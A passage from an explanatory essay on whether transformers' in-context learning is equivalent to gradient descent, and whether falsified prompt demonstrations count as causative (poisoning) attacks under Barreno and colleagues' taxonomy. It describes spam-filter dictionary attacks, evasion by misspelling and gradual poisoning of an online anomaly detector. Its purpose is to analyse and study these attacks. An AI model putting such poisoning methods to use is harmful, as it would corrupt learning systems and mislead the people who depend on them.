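The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so it produces the same output. The only condition is that $a$ is not zero.

As an example, let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, with $a = (1,0)$ and $\delta = (0,1)$. With the full context, multiplying by $W$ gives $(1,1)$. Without $Y$ it gives only $(1,0)$. The formula yields

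$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the new matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, as required.

This $\Delta W$ has rank 1 because it is the product of one column and one row. It affects an input only through the input's component along $a$, so the input $(0,1)$ passes through unchanged. Dherin and colleagues prove that no smaller change (measured by the sum of its squared entries) has the required effect, but larger changes can. For example, adding a matrix with the rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ to $W$ also turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, but it turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,2)$. The block's output for one token therefore does not determine which change of weights the context corresponds to.

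### Extension to full transformers

Practical transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Part of the context's effect therefore reaches the end of the block without passing through the feed-forward network, and changing $W$ cannot reproduce that part. To account for it, Dherin and colleagues also add $\delta$ to the feed-forward network's final bias. With both changes in every block, the identity holds for a whole stack. They checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the outputs of the blocks agreed to within about $10^{-6}$.

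Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, started from an earlier version of the theorem, which covered only the last token and the first block. They extended it to every token position and every block, and to the common design in which a block normalises its vectors before the attention layer and again before the feed-forward network. The general formula is

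$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i-f)\,f^{T}}{\lVert f\rVert^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the feed-forward network's input at position $i$ with the context and $f$ (here a vector) is its input when the block receives only the last token. Each position needs its own update. The formula can even reproduce the output for one token by starting from a different token, because the update also makes up for the difference between the two tokens. It works for any pair of vectors as long as $f$ is not zero.

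Innocenti and Achour confirmed their result on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They left tests on language models to future work, and their analysis covers generating only one token, not a whole answer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar theorem for a block modelled on Google's Gemma language models, in which the feed-forward network starts with two weight matrices instead of one. The proof requires certain intermediate values in that network to be nonzero.

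### Writing the updates as gradient descent

So far nothing in the identity involves gradients. Dherin and colleagues introduce them by adding the context one token at a time. Let $a_i$ be the attention output for $x$ when the context consists of its first $i$ tokens, so that $a_0$ is the output with no context at all, and let $W_i$ be the weights that stand in for those $i$ tokens. Adding the next token changes the weights by

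$$W_{i+1}-W_i = \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1}-a_i)\,a_0^{T}}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2}.$$

Proposition 2.6 of their paper rewrites this as online gradient descent, which takes one step per data point and may use a different loss (the error to reduce) at each step:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla L_i(W_i),\qquad h = \frac{1}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2},\qquad L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^{T}W).$$

The matrix $\Delta_i$ is the change $W_{i+1}-W_i$ divided by $-h$. The trace is the sum of each entry of $\Delta_i$ times the matching entry of $W$, so the gradient of this loss is $\Delta_i$ for every $W$.

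When gradient descent fits a line, the examples determine the error and the error determines the update. Proposition 2.6 works in the opposite order, starting from a known update and defining a loss whose gradient matches it. Dherin and colleagues remark that one can write any additive sequence of updates this way. Suppose a weight jumps at random from 0 to 5 and then to −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, these jumps are gradient steps on the losses $-50W$ and $70W$, even though no learning takes place. Unlike the squared error, these losses have no minimum, so they do not define a best value of $W$.

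The same prompt corresponds to more than one such sequence of weight changes. Dherin and colleagues describe an alternative that removes tokens one by one from the front of the prompt and multiplies the weights by a factor each time. The intermediate and final weights generally differ from those in the first sequence, but the block's output is the same.

### Equal outputs and learning

The theorem shows that two calculations give the same output. For a model to learn from its demonstrations as it would from training, the examples must determine an error, and the model's answers must change in a way that reduces it. The two outputs can match without any such process.

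The model never computes $\Delta W$. During a forward pass, the attention layer produces $a+\delta$ directly and the network multiplies it by the stored $W$. Separating $a$ from $\delta$ would require running the attention layer again without the deleted text. The update is implicit in the sense that applying it would produce the same output. The lack of an explicit update is alone a weak objection to the comparison with learning, since von Oswald and colleagues' attention layer does not store the weight of its linear model either.

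The dependence on the last token is a larger difference from fine-tuning, which produces one set of weights for all later inputs. Both $a$ and $\delta$ change with the token the model is processing, so the film website's demonstrations would correspond to one update for the query "I wanted my money back" and another for a different review. A longer answer would need a new update for each token. In the 2×2 example, if another token has $a = (0,1)$ and $\delta = (1,0)$, the update for the first token has no effect on it. A single matrix could work for both tokens, but in general it could not also work for a third.

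Dherin and colleagues therefore look for an approximation that works for all queries. They compute the exact updates for a set of sample queries, then use least squares to find the single matrix that best approximates them. They call this matrix a "thought patch". In a one-layer model trained on regression, they used between 1 and 100 sample queries and tested the patch on 100 others. The patched model came closer to the original as the number of sample queries grew. This is nearer to fine-tuning, because the same weights are used for new inputs, but someone has to calculate and install the patch.

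The identity also holds for any text and any weights, including untrained ones, because its proof does not rely on labels, errors or training. A prompt of random characters has an update $\Delta W$, and so does a prompt in a model with random weights that cannot learn from examples. Dherin and colleagues compared the two calculations at successive points in a model's training, and the losses agreed throughout, whether or not the model had become good at the task. Because the identity holds whatever answer a model gives, it is not evidence that the model is doing gradient descent. The true and falsified versions of the third review each have an update, and the formula alone does not predict how either will affect the model's answer. Harmless instructions have updates too, so the identity cannot by itself determine whether an attack is poisoning.

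### When the updates do reflect learning

Dherin and colleagues argue that the updates are more than an algebraic coincidence. One of their reasons is a special case: for linear attention and prompts made of regression examples, their framework recovers learning by least squares. The two demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) from the previous section show how this can happen. Take the attention layer constructed there, with the same step size, and let it feed into a network whose $W$ is the identity. Without the demonstrations, the token for the query 3 is $(3,0)$. With them, it becomes $(3,-6)$. So $a = (3,0)$, $\delta = (0,-6)$ and

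$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}0\\-6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry −2 is the weight of 2 that gradient descent found, with the construction's reversed sign. Every nonzero query gives the same matrix in this example, but with multidimensional inputs, the update for a query contains only the part of the fitted weights in the direction of that query. The learning in this example comes from the attention weights, which make $\delta$ equal to the gradient-descent prediction. The theorem then transfers $\delta$ into $\Delta W$, as it would for any other $\delta$.

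Dherin and colleagues also compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning. They used a one-layer transformer that had already learned to solve regression problems from a prompt, with two-dimensional inputs and contexts of 100 examples. They calculated the implicit update of the feed-forward weights as the number of examples grew. They also fine-tuned the same weights by gradient descent on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. Both methods lowered the test loss in similar ways, and they describe the two kinds of update as "highly aligned", based on the cosine of the angle between them.

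This result is evidence about the model and not just the algebra, since the identity does not guarantee that implicit updates will resemble those of fine-tuning. However, it comes from a very small model trained specifically for in-context regression. The LessWrong essay's objection to Dai and colleagues also applies here, because two methods may change the weights in similar directions simply because both fit the same data.

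In another experiment, Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. The theorem covers both architectures. With attention, the changes in the implicit weights shrank towards zero as the context grew, while with the recurrent network they remained unstable. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. Any method that settles on an answer as examples accumulate, including kernel smoothing, would also be expected to produce shrinking changes, so they do not show that the model is using gradient descent.

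### Scores in place of answers

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, return to attention weights chosen for a purpose, but with a different kind of prompt. The prompt contains several earlier outputs for the same input, each with a score, and an instruction to produce a better one. Kaneko and Baldwin compare the model's response with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, meaning it follows the gradient of the expected score.

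In their construction, each token holds a vector $y_i$ for an output and its score $r_i$. The key extracts the score and the value extracts the output, so that linear attention adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,y_i$$

to the vector from which the model predicts its next output. If the scores are 2 and 4, subtracting their average gives −1 and 1, and the layer moves the vector away from the first output and towards the second. This matches the REINFORCE update exactly, but only for a single layer of linear attention, with scores centred in this way and an output matrix equal to the identity. Even then, the match concerns a change in an intermediate vector, not in the model's weights. Outside these conditions, Kaneko and Baldwin claim only a structural analogy. They present the construction as proof that suitable weights exist and do not claim that pretrained models have them.

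They then tested pretrained models on prompts that each contained eight scored outputs. In five open-weight models, outputs with higher scores became more likely relative to the others, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74 across models and tasks. The correlations fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the scores, which is good evidence that the models used the scores themselves. Kaneko and Baldwin also trained models for one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and compared the resulting probability changes with those from prompting. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.45 for every combination of model and task.

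These models had many layers of softmax attention and received uncentred scores, so the exact result does not apply to them. The prompts also included an explicit instruction to produce a higher-scoring output. A model that followed this instruction by some other method would also favour the high-scoring examples, and its probabilities would shift in roughly the same direction as those of a model trained with REINFORCE.

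## Evidence that pretrained language models learn differently

The constructions show what a transformer can compute with suitable weights, and the exact identity holds for any weights, but neither establishes what a language model does after ordinary training on text. Shen and colleagues distinguish the claim that suitable weights exist from the claim that pretraining produces them. In the strong form they state, the second claim is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, either on the whole model or on a smaller model inside it, for any weights that ordinary pretraining produces and any well-defined task.

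This claim is so general that a single counterexample would refute it, and Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong. A version limited to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations could still be true despite their objections.

Some of those objections concern the weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the key and query matrices are almost all zeros. At the width of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices to be zero. In the real model, far fewer are even close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which a model represents its inputs. Rotating every token's vector and adjusting the matrices to match would make the zero entries nonzero without changing the model's outputs.

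Their objection about training is harder to answer. Researchers train the regression models only on sequences of examples from the same kind of task they later use to test them. A language model's training text isn't arranged this way, so an algorithm that appears in the regression models need not appear in language models.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same demonstrations

Shen and colleagues also ran both procedures on LLaMA-7B. They took up to eight demonstrations from each of four classification datasets, put them in a prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations for 200 passes at several learning rates. Since the small model in the constructions might occupy only part of the network, they also tried fine-tuning just the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle of the model or near its end.

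In most settings, prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning and improved faster as the number of demonstrations grew. On AGNews, a set of news items sorted by topic, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512. On SST-2, it reached 0.49 and 0.75. Fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples to perform about as well as prompting did with a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits such small sets, whereas a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it learned about it in pretraining.

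This counts against the idea that prompting amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' hypothesis that the forward pass fits a small linear model to features the transformer has already computed. Such a model could need far fewer examples than a network with 7 billion weights.

The researchers also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each procedure. If six tokens appear in both lists, the overlap is 0.6. The overlap was much higher between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders than between a prompt and a fine-tuned model. However, models fine-tuned at different learning rates and for different numbers of passes also overlapped little with one another, except early in training. The low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning may therefore reflect how much repeated training on a few examples disturbs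 a model, rather than a difference specific to prompting.

With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning came close to the accuracy of prompting on each dataset, but which version did so varied between datasets. Experimenters can often match accuracy if they choose the learning rate, the number of passes and the layer separately for each dataset, so a match is weak evidence that fine-tuning and prompting share a mechanism.

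### The argument from order

Shen and colleagues have a more general argument, based on the order of the demonstrations. Suppose that some training procedure is equivalent to prompting. For any demonstrations and any query, the prompted model must then give the same output as a model that the procedure has trained on those demonstrations. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be two orderings of the same demonstrations, and let $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ be the weights that the procedure produces from them. Subtracting one equality from the other gives

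$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A, x) - M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B, x) = M_{\Theta_A}(x) - M_{\Theta_B}(x).$$

If prompting were equivalent to ordinary gradient descent, reordering the demonstrations would change the outputs of both by the same amount. Ordinary gradient descent averages the contributions of all the examples before each update, so their order does not affect its output. Reordering the demonstrations does change the outputs of real language models, so prompting is not equivalent to ordinary gradient descent.

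Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten random orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more after prompting than after fine-tuning, and tests on Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

The argument is valid, but it applies only to procedures that ignore order. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also process examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their models. In the line-fitting example, with a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, processing (1, 3), (2, 6) and the false example (3, −9) in that order moves the weight to 0.3, then 1.38, then −2.56. If the false example comes first, the weight moves to −2.7, then −2.13, then −0.08. For a new input of 4, the prediction is −10.2 with the first order and −0.3 with the second. Ordinary gradient descent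 predicts −1.6 after one update with either order.

Shen and colleagues anticipated this reply and also tested stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, and Adam, a common refinement of it. Both were still much less sensitive to order than prompting. But they measured sensitivity only every 20 passes over the examples, up to 200, and found that it fell as training went on. A forward pass processes the demonstrations once, so the closest comparison would be a single pass of training, when the most recent example has the greatest influence.

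The constructions can also produce order effects. The derivation for one attention layer let every demonstration attend to every other, but most language models use causal attention, in which a token receives information only from earlier tokens. In a single layer this doesn't change the answer, since the query comes last and receives information from all the demonstrations. With several layers it does change the answer, because the first layer adjusts each demonstration's target using only the demonstrations before it, and the next layer works from those adjusted targets. The resulting procedure is close to ordinary gradient descent but depends on the order of the demonstrations.

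The order argument rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, on the whole model or on a small internal one, but it doesn't rule out a sequential procedure. A more demanding test would be to check whether the reorderings of a prompt's examples that make a label more likely also make it more likely after one pass of training on those examples in the same order.

### Untrained models and later layers

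Deutch and colleagues re-examined the similarity scores that Dai and colleagues had offered as evidence from real language models. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before calculating how prompting and fine-tuning changed it. Deutch and colleagues show that this scaling can make unrelated changes look similar. Two random, unrelated changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original output, score 0.25 because each scaled difference contains part of the original output. That score is slightly higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on the smaller of the two models, removing the scaling lowered the average from 0.19 to 0.10.

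They then ran the comparison on models with random weights. On SST-2, the trained model scored 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09. An untrained model cannot learn from demonstrations, so its score cannot come from a learning algorithm acquired in training. Results on a second measure, based on changes in the attention scores, were mixed. The trained model scored much higher than the untrained one on one sentiment dataset (0.31 against 0.05) but about the same on another task (0.25 against 0.26). Both measures assume that every layer of the prompted model changes in the same way as the matching layer of the fine-tuned model, so low scores do not rule out a looser correspondence.

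Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural difference, which they call layer causality. Fine-tuning updates each layer using the error at the end of the model, which depends on all the later layers. In a forward pass, a layer's computation depends only on the layers before it, so it can't use that information.

They therefore designed a version of gradient descent without this problem. It treats each layer's output as the model's final output, measures the error of the resulting prediction, and updates only that layer. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the changes in attention scores. These similarities were still low, and they fell on AGNews. The average increase may be partly because the new method makes larger updates.

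Layer causality is a problem for the idea that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the transformer itself. It does not affect the constructions, because they train a small linear model whose gradient a single layer can compute. Deutch and colleagues note that the two groups of researchers use "gradient descent" to mean these two different kinds of training.

### Faster methods in regression models

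Even for small models trained on regression, gradient descent may be the wrong description. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression problems with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples. They trained a separate output layer for each depth to see what the model would have answered after each layer.

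They compared these answers with an iterative form of Newton's method. For a model with one weight, the best fit is the sum of the products $x_iy_i$ divided by the sum $s$ of the squared inputs. The method approximates the division by repeatedly improving an estimate $m$ of $1/s$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 2m - m^2 s .$$

For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the two sums are 10 and 5. Starting from $m = 0.1$, Newton's method gives estimates of 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, so the fitted weight goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Gradient descent halves the error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares the relative error. With several input dimensions, $m$ and $s$ become matrices.

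Each layer of the transformer from about the third to the ninth made roughly as much progress as three steps of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match this progress would have grown exponentially with depth. The transformer also worked on inputs that varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, where gradient descent took about 2,000 steps. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ steps of Newton's method with $k+8$ layers, although the proof replaces the softmax and uses non-causal attention.

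They do not claim that the model uses this exact method, because another fast method matched the model in a similar way. They also report a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach the same speed. Whether the trained model "does gradient descent" therefore depends partly on how much the method can be modified and still be called gradient descent. Their result is evidence against plain gradient descent in the setting where that explanation had the most support.

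Another problem with the regression models is that their examples are usually independent of one another, while pieces of real text are not. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied regression prompts with correlated inputs. When only the demonstrations were correlated with one another, the prompt worked like a shorter prompt of independent examples. When the query was also correlated with them, errors fell, much more with softmax attention than with linear attention. Theories based on linear attention therefore miss an advantage that softmax attention has on sequential data.

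### Inference over known tasks

The main alternative account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the hypotheses are tasks or topics from the model's pretraining, and that the demonstrations are evidence about which one the prompt involves.

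The film reviews can illustrate this. Suppose that a model considers two tasks, labelling reviews by sentiment and labelling them the opposite way round, with priors of 95% and 5%. Suppose also that it expects one label in ten to be wrong under either task. After two true labels and one false one, the probability of the ordinary task is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.994 .$$

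The false label does no harm, but if all three labels are false, the probability of the ordinary task drops to about 3%. In line fitting from a weight of zero, by contrast, a single false answer spoiled the result because the procedure had no prior knowledge to outweigh it.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) formalizes the idea for regression. Each prompt uses a function drawn at random from a randomly chosen type of task. The predictor with the lowest average squared error averages the predictions of all possible functions, weighted by their probability given the demonstrations. A trained model's error consists of its gap from this ideal predictor and the uncertainty that remains after the demonstrations. Uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The theorems concern a simplified transformer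 that gives every demonstration equal attention, so they do not extend to language models.

Wakayama and Suzuki note that if the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, the ideal prediction depends only on which demonstrations the prompt contains, not on their order. A language model whose predictions change with the order therefore departs from this ideal as well as from ordinary gradient descent.

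The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can also both be right, because gradient descent can be a way of computing the answer that Bayesian inference defines as best given the prior. For example, when a linear rule is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero and the noise is normally distributed, ridge regression gives the Bayesian prediction, and gradient descent on ridge regression's penalised error converges to it.

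*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 pairs of numbers from a randomly generated curve and asked for the next value. It compared their errors with those of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method given the true distribution of the curves as its prior. As examples accumulated, the models' errors approached those of the Bayesian method. They were also well below the errors expected from copying the value of the nearest earlier input. The models were therefore doing more than looking up examples, but similar errors do not show which method they used.

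Brown and colleagues left open whether a model recognises a known task or learns a new one, and that question applies to all of these accounts. Pan and colleagues (2023), whom Shen and colleagues cite, try to separate the two. The best-known evidence for recognition is Min and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which random labels did little harm to performance. With two labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, so on balance they support neither the ordinary task nor its reverse. In the Bayesian example, the prior would then determine the answer, and the model would keep labelling by sentiment.

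Later experiments with systematically false labels qualify that result. In Krishna Kumar's tests, eight flipped labels brought accuracy on SST-2 down to roughly chance level, so the labels do matter. But a model that had learned the reversed labelling as well as it knew the ordinary one would have scored about 7.5%. The false labels overrode the model's knowledge of sentiment, but the model did not learn the opposite rule in its place. This result fits neither pure recognition of a known task, which the false labels would not have affected, nor fitting the demonstrations from scratch, which would have produced reversed answers. Wakayama and Suzuki report that Lin and Lee (2024) offer a probabilistic model that allows for both retrieving a known task and learning a new one.

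### Facts and artificial languages

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares how models generalise from the same material when it appears in a prompt and when they are fine-tuned on it. The experiments mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The material was largely invented facts rather than demonstrations, so the results concern learning from context in a broader sense than learning from examples.

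One dataset describes fictional celebrities, for example by naming a person and then the film she directed. In the test, the model is given the description and must supply the name. With the whole dataset in its context, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, because it always chose names that had appeared in the answer position during training. If the model could use its prompt only in the way fine-tuning uses training data, it should have failed in both cases.

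The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on statements with nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It was also smaller on a larger set of connected facts about animals and objects, where fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. Questions about categories for which the data gave only one fact remained hard with either method. Fine-tuning matched prompting, and sometimes outperformed it, when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model draw inferences from the data in context and then added those inferences to the training set. Much of the difference is therefore in which conclusions each method draws from the data without added inferences.

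Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, generated meaningless strings of symbols from artificial grammars. They presented up to 1,024 of these strings to 18 open models, either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then scored each model on the extent to which it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. This score makes prompting and fine-tuning easier to compare than raw probabilities do, since raw probabilities also depend on the length and content of the prompt.

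Fine-tuning was better than prompting on new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on strings from different languages. The two methods assigned similar probabilities to strings while a model had only partly learned the language, but the probabilities diverged as it improved. This is a reason for caution about experiments in which prompting and fine-tuning look alike after a few examples. The results of prompting also depended on which symbols the grammar used, even when the rules stayed the same, while those of fine-tuning hardly did. A procedure that learned only from the strings would be unaffected by the choice of symbols, so the prompted models' earlier training on those symbols presumably affected their results.

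The two studies reached different conclusions about which method generalises better, which is unsurprising given how different their tasks are. Both found that prompting and fine-tuning can lead to different generalisations from the same data. The models in Ghosh and colleagues' study had at most 13 billion weights, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is two years old, so it is uncertain how large these differences are in the leading models of 2026.

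### Three senses of equivalence

Some of the disagreement arises because "equivalent to gradient descent" can mean three things. It can mean that in-context learning and gradient descent give the same outputs on a particular set of examples, that they use the same algorithm with corresponding intermediate steps, or that they respond the same way when the examples change.

Two methods can make the same predictions from one set of data but respond quite differently to a false example. Given the input-answer pairs (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9), least squares fits a weight of 3. So does a method that divides each answer by its input and takes the median of the ratios. Both predict 12 for an input of 4. If an outsider changes the last answer to −9, the ratios become 3, 3 and −3. Their median is still 3, so the second method still predicts 12. Least squares now fits a weight of −0.86 and predicts −3.4.

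Gradient descent also reaches −0.86 if it runs until it converges. It makes many small updates, whereas the least-squares formula needs a single division, but the two algorithms respond identically to any change in the data.

Dherin and colleagues' exact identity shows only that the outputs are equal for a given prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues show that the algorithms are equivalent for specially chosen weights. Fu and colleagues also study the algorithm, by tracking a model's answers from layer to layer. Shen and colleagues test how models respond to changed data, but they change only the order of the examples, not their content.

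How a learner responds to changed data matters most to someone who falsifies a review. An attack designed for one learner can work on another that uses a different algorithm if both react to the false example in the same way. Similar accuracy on true examples does not guarantee that they will. To test this, an experimenter would have to falsify the same examples in a prompt and in a fine-tuning set, then compare how the answers to each query change.

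## What makes an attack causative and what makes data training data

The standard names for attacks on learning systems predate large language models and come from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defined causative attacks as those that "alter the training process through influence over the training data". Exploratory attacks leave the training process alone and try to discover information about the learner, for example by probing it.

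Two later papers kept the definition of causative attacks almost unchanged, but their definitions of exploratory attacks differ. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, wrote that exploratory attacks exploit misclassifications without affecting training, which covers sending crafted inputs as well as gathering information. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (not the NIST terminology of the same title), returned to the 2006 wording. Both papers base the distinction on the attacker's capability. A causative attacker can influence the data that the defender uses to build the classifier, while an exploratory attacker can only send the classifier new inputs.

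The same taxonomy also sorts attacks by the harm they cause and by whether they are targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Huang and colleagues add privacy attacks to these two. Any of these attacks may be causative or not.

### Four attacks on a spam filter

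SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from a user's labelled email. It gives each word a score for how strongly the word indicates spam, combines the scores of the words in a message, and marks the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper uses a filter of this type to illustrate the taxonomy:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless messages containing the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal email |
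| **Exploratory** | Misspell the telltale words in a spam, or replace them with synonyms | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

In the paper's example of the first attack, the spam reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The attacker first exposes the filter to the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which looks the same to a filter that ignores word order. The last attack does not exploit anything the filter has learned. According to the paper, exploratory availability attacks on learning components are rare, probably because an attacker with no control over the learning has easier ways to disrupt a service.

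Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested causative availability attacks on SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a huge number of words, and the filter trains on these emails as spam. Suppose, as a simplification, that a word's score is the share of messages containing it that are spam. If "invoice" has appeared in 2 spam messages and 18 legitimate ones, its score is 0.1. After 60 attack emails containing it, its score is 62/80, or about 0.78. A word that has appeared in only one legitimate message and no spam goes from 0 to 0.5 after one attack email.

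Huang and colleagues explain that most words are rare, so their scores are easy to change, and that an ordinary email usually contains several rare words. An attacker who puts a whole dictionary into training emails can therefore affect most future messages. Controlling 1% of the training messages, or about 100 emails in a set of 10,000, was enough to make the filter useless. A list of 90,000 common words from the discussion network Usenet did more damage than an English dictionary because it included slang and misspellings.

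The filter receives the attack emails correctly labeled as spam, so a causative attack doesn't require false labels. The attack on demonstrations by He and colleagues doesn't require them either.

### The game between attacker and defender

Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper also states the distinction formally, as a game. The defender moves first and chooses a learning procedure $H$, which takes a set of labelled examples and returns a classifier. In the exploratory game, the attacker then chooses a procedure $A_E$ for influencing the inputs that the classifier will face. After both have chosen, the game runs as follows:

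$$X \sim P_T, \qquad f = H(X), \qquad P_E = A_E(X, f), \qquad E \sim P_E .$$

The training set $X$ comes from a distribution $P_T$ that the attacker does not control. The learning procedure turns $X$ into the classifier $f$. The attacker's procedure then produces a distribution $P_E$, from which the evaluation set $E$ comes. It may use whatever the attacker knows about $X$ and $f$, including what the attacker has found out by sending test inputs. The outcome is the total cost of the classifier's answers on $E$,

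$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x, f(x), y),$$

where $C$ assigns a cost to answering $f(x)$ when the right answer is $y$.

The causative game differs only in that the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$ that shapes $P_T$, and so influences $X$ and, through $X$, $f$. The spammer with the watches uses both $A_T$ and $A_E$, first sending harmless messages that mis-train the filter and then sending the spam that it now lets through.

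In the line-fitting example, gradient descent is $H$, the three pairs are $X$, and the fitted line is $f$. An outsider who changes the third answer from 9 to −9 alters $X$, which changes the prediction for every input except 0. If the outsider instead changes the new input from 4 to −4, that alters $E$ and changes only the answer to that input.

In the game, $X$ must exist before $H$ can produce $f$, but no step specifies when a system goes into service. An email counts as training data in this scheme because $H$ uses it to produce $f$.

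### The stage reading and the functional reading

The definitions allow two readings. On the stage reading, an attack is causative if the attacker acts before deployment and exploratory if they act afterwards. On the functional reading, an attack is causative if it influences the data from which a learner forms its predictor, regardless of when it does so.

The readings agree for a spam filter that its developer trains once and then installs. They also agree for a filter that retrains every week, if each retraining counts as the start of a new stage. The attack emails arrive while last week's filter is running, but before the filter they corrupt is trained. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper names this timing as the main limitation of the first attack, since the attacker has to make sure the filter retrains on the harmless messages before the spam campaign begins.

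The readings come apart when training and use are not separate periods, and when a learner has no separate training computation at all.

### A learner that trains while in use

Barreno and colleagues discuss the first case in their 2006 paper. An online learner keeps training on new data as it works. They note that this may make causative attacks easier, because the learner's predictions change over time and an attacker can shape the change. Gradual attacks may also be hard to detect.

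Its worked example is a detector of abnormal network traffic. The detector represents each event as a point and accepts as normal every point within a fixed distance $R$ of the average of its training data. It then adds the accepted points to that data and recalculates the average. An attacker wants it to accept a point $G$ that is too far away. The best strategy is to send points at the edge of the accepted region closest to $G$. The detector accepts them, and each one moves the average a little closer to $G$.

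If the detector starts with $N$ legitimate points and the centre has to move by $D$ times the radius, the attacker needs at least

$$M \ge N\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

points. Suppose that the detector has 100 legitimate points, its centre is at 0 and its radius is 1. To get a point at 2 accepted, the attacker must move the centre to 1, which takes at least 172 points. Getting a point at 4 accepted takes at least 1,909. The cost grows exponentially because old points stay in the average and hold it back. The formula assumes that all new data come from the attacker.

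Every one of these points reaches a working detector as ordinary input. The detector first classifies the point, which puts it in $E$, and then learns from it, which puts it in $X$ for the next round. The 2006 paper calls the attack causative, although on a strict stage reading it would be exploratory, since the system was in service throughout. The stage reading could fit this case if each update counted as a short training stage, but "before deployment" would then only mean "before the update that uses the data", which is the functional reading.

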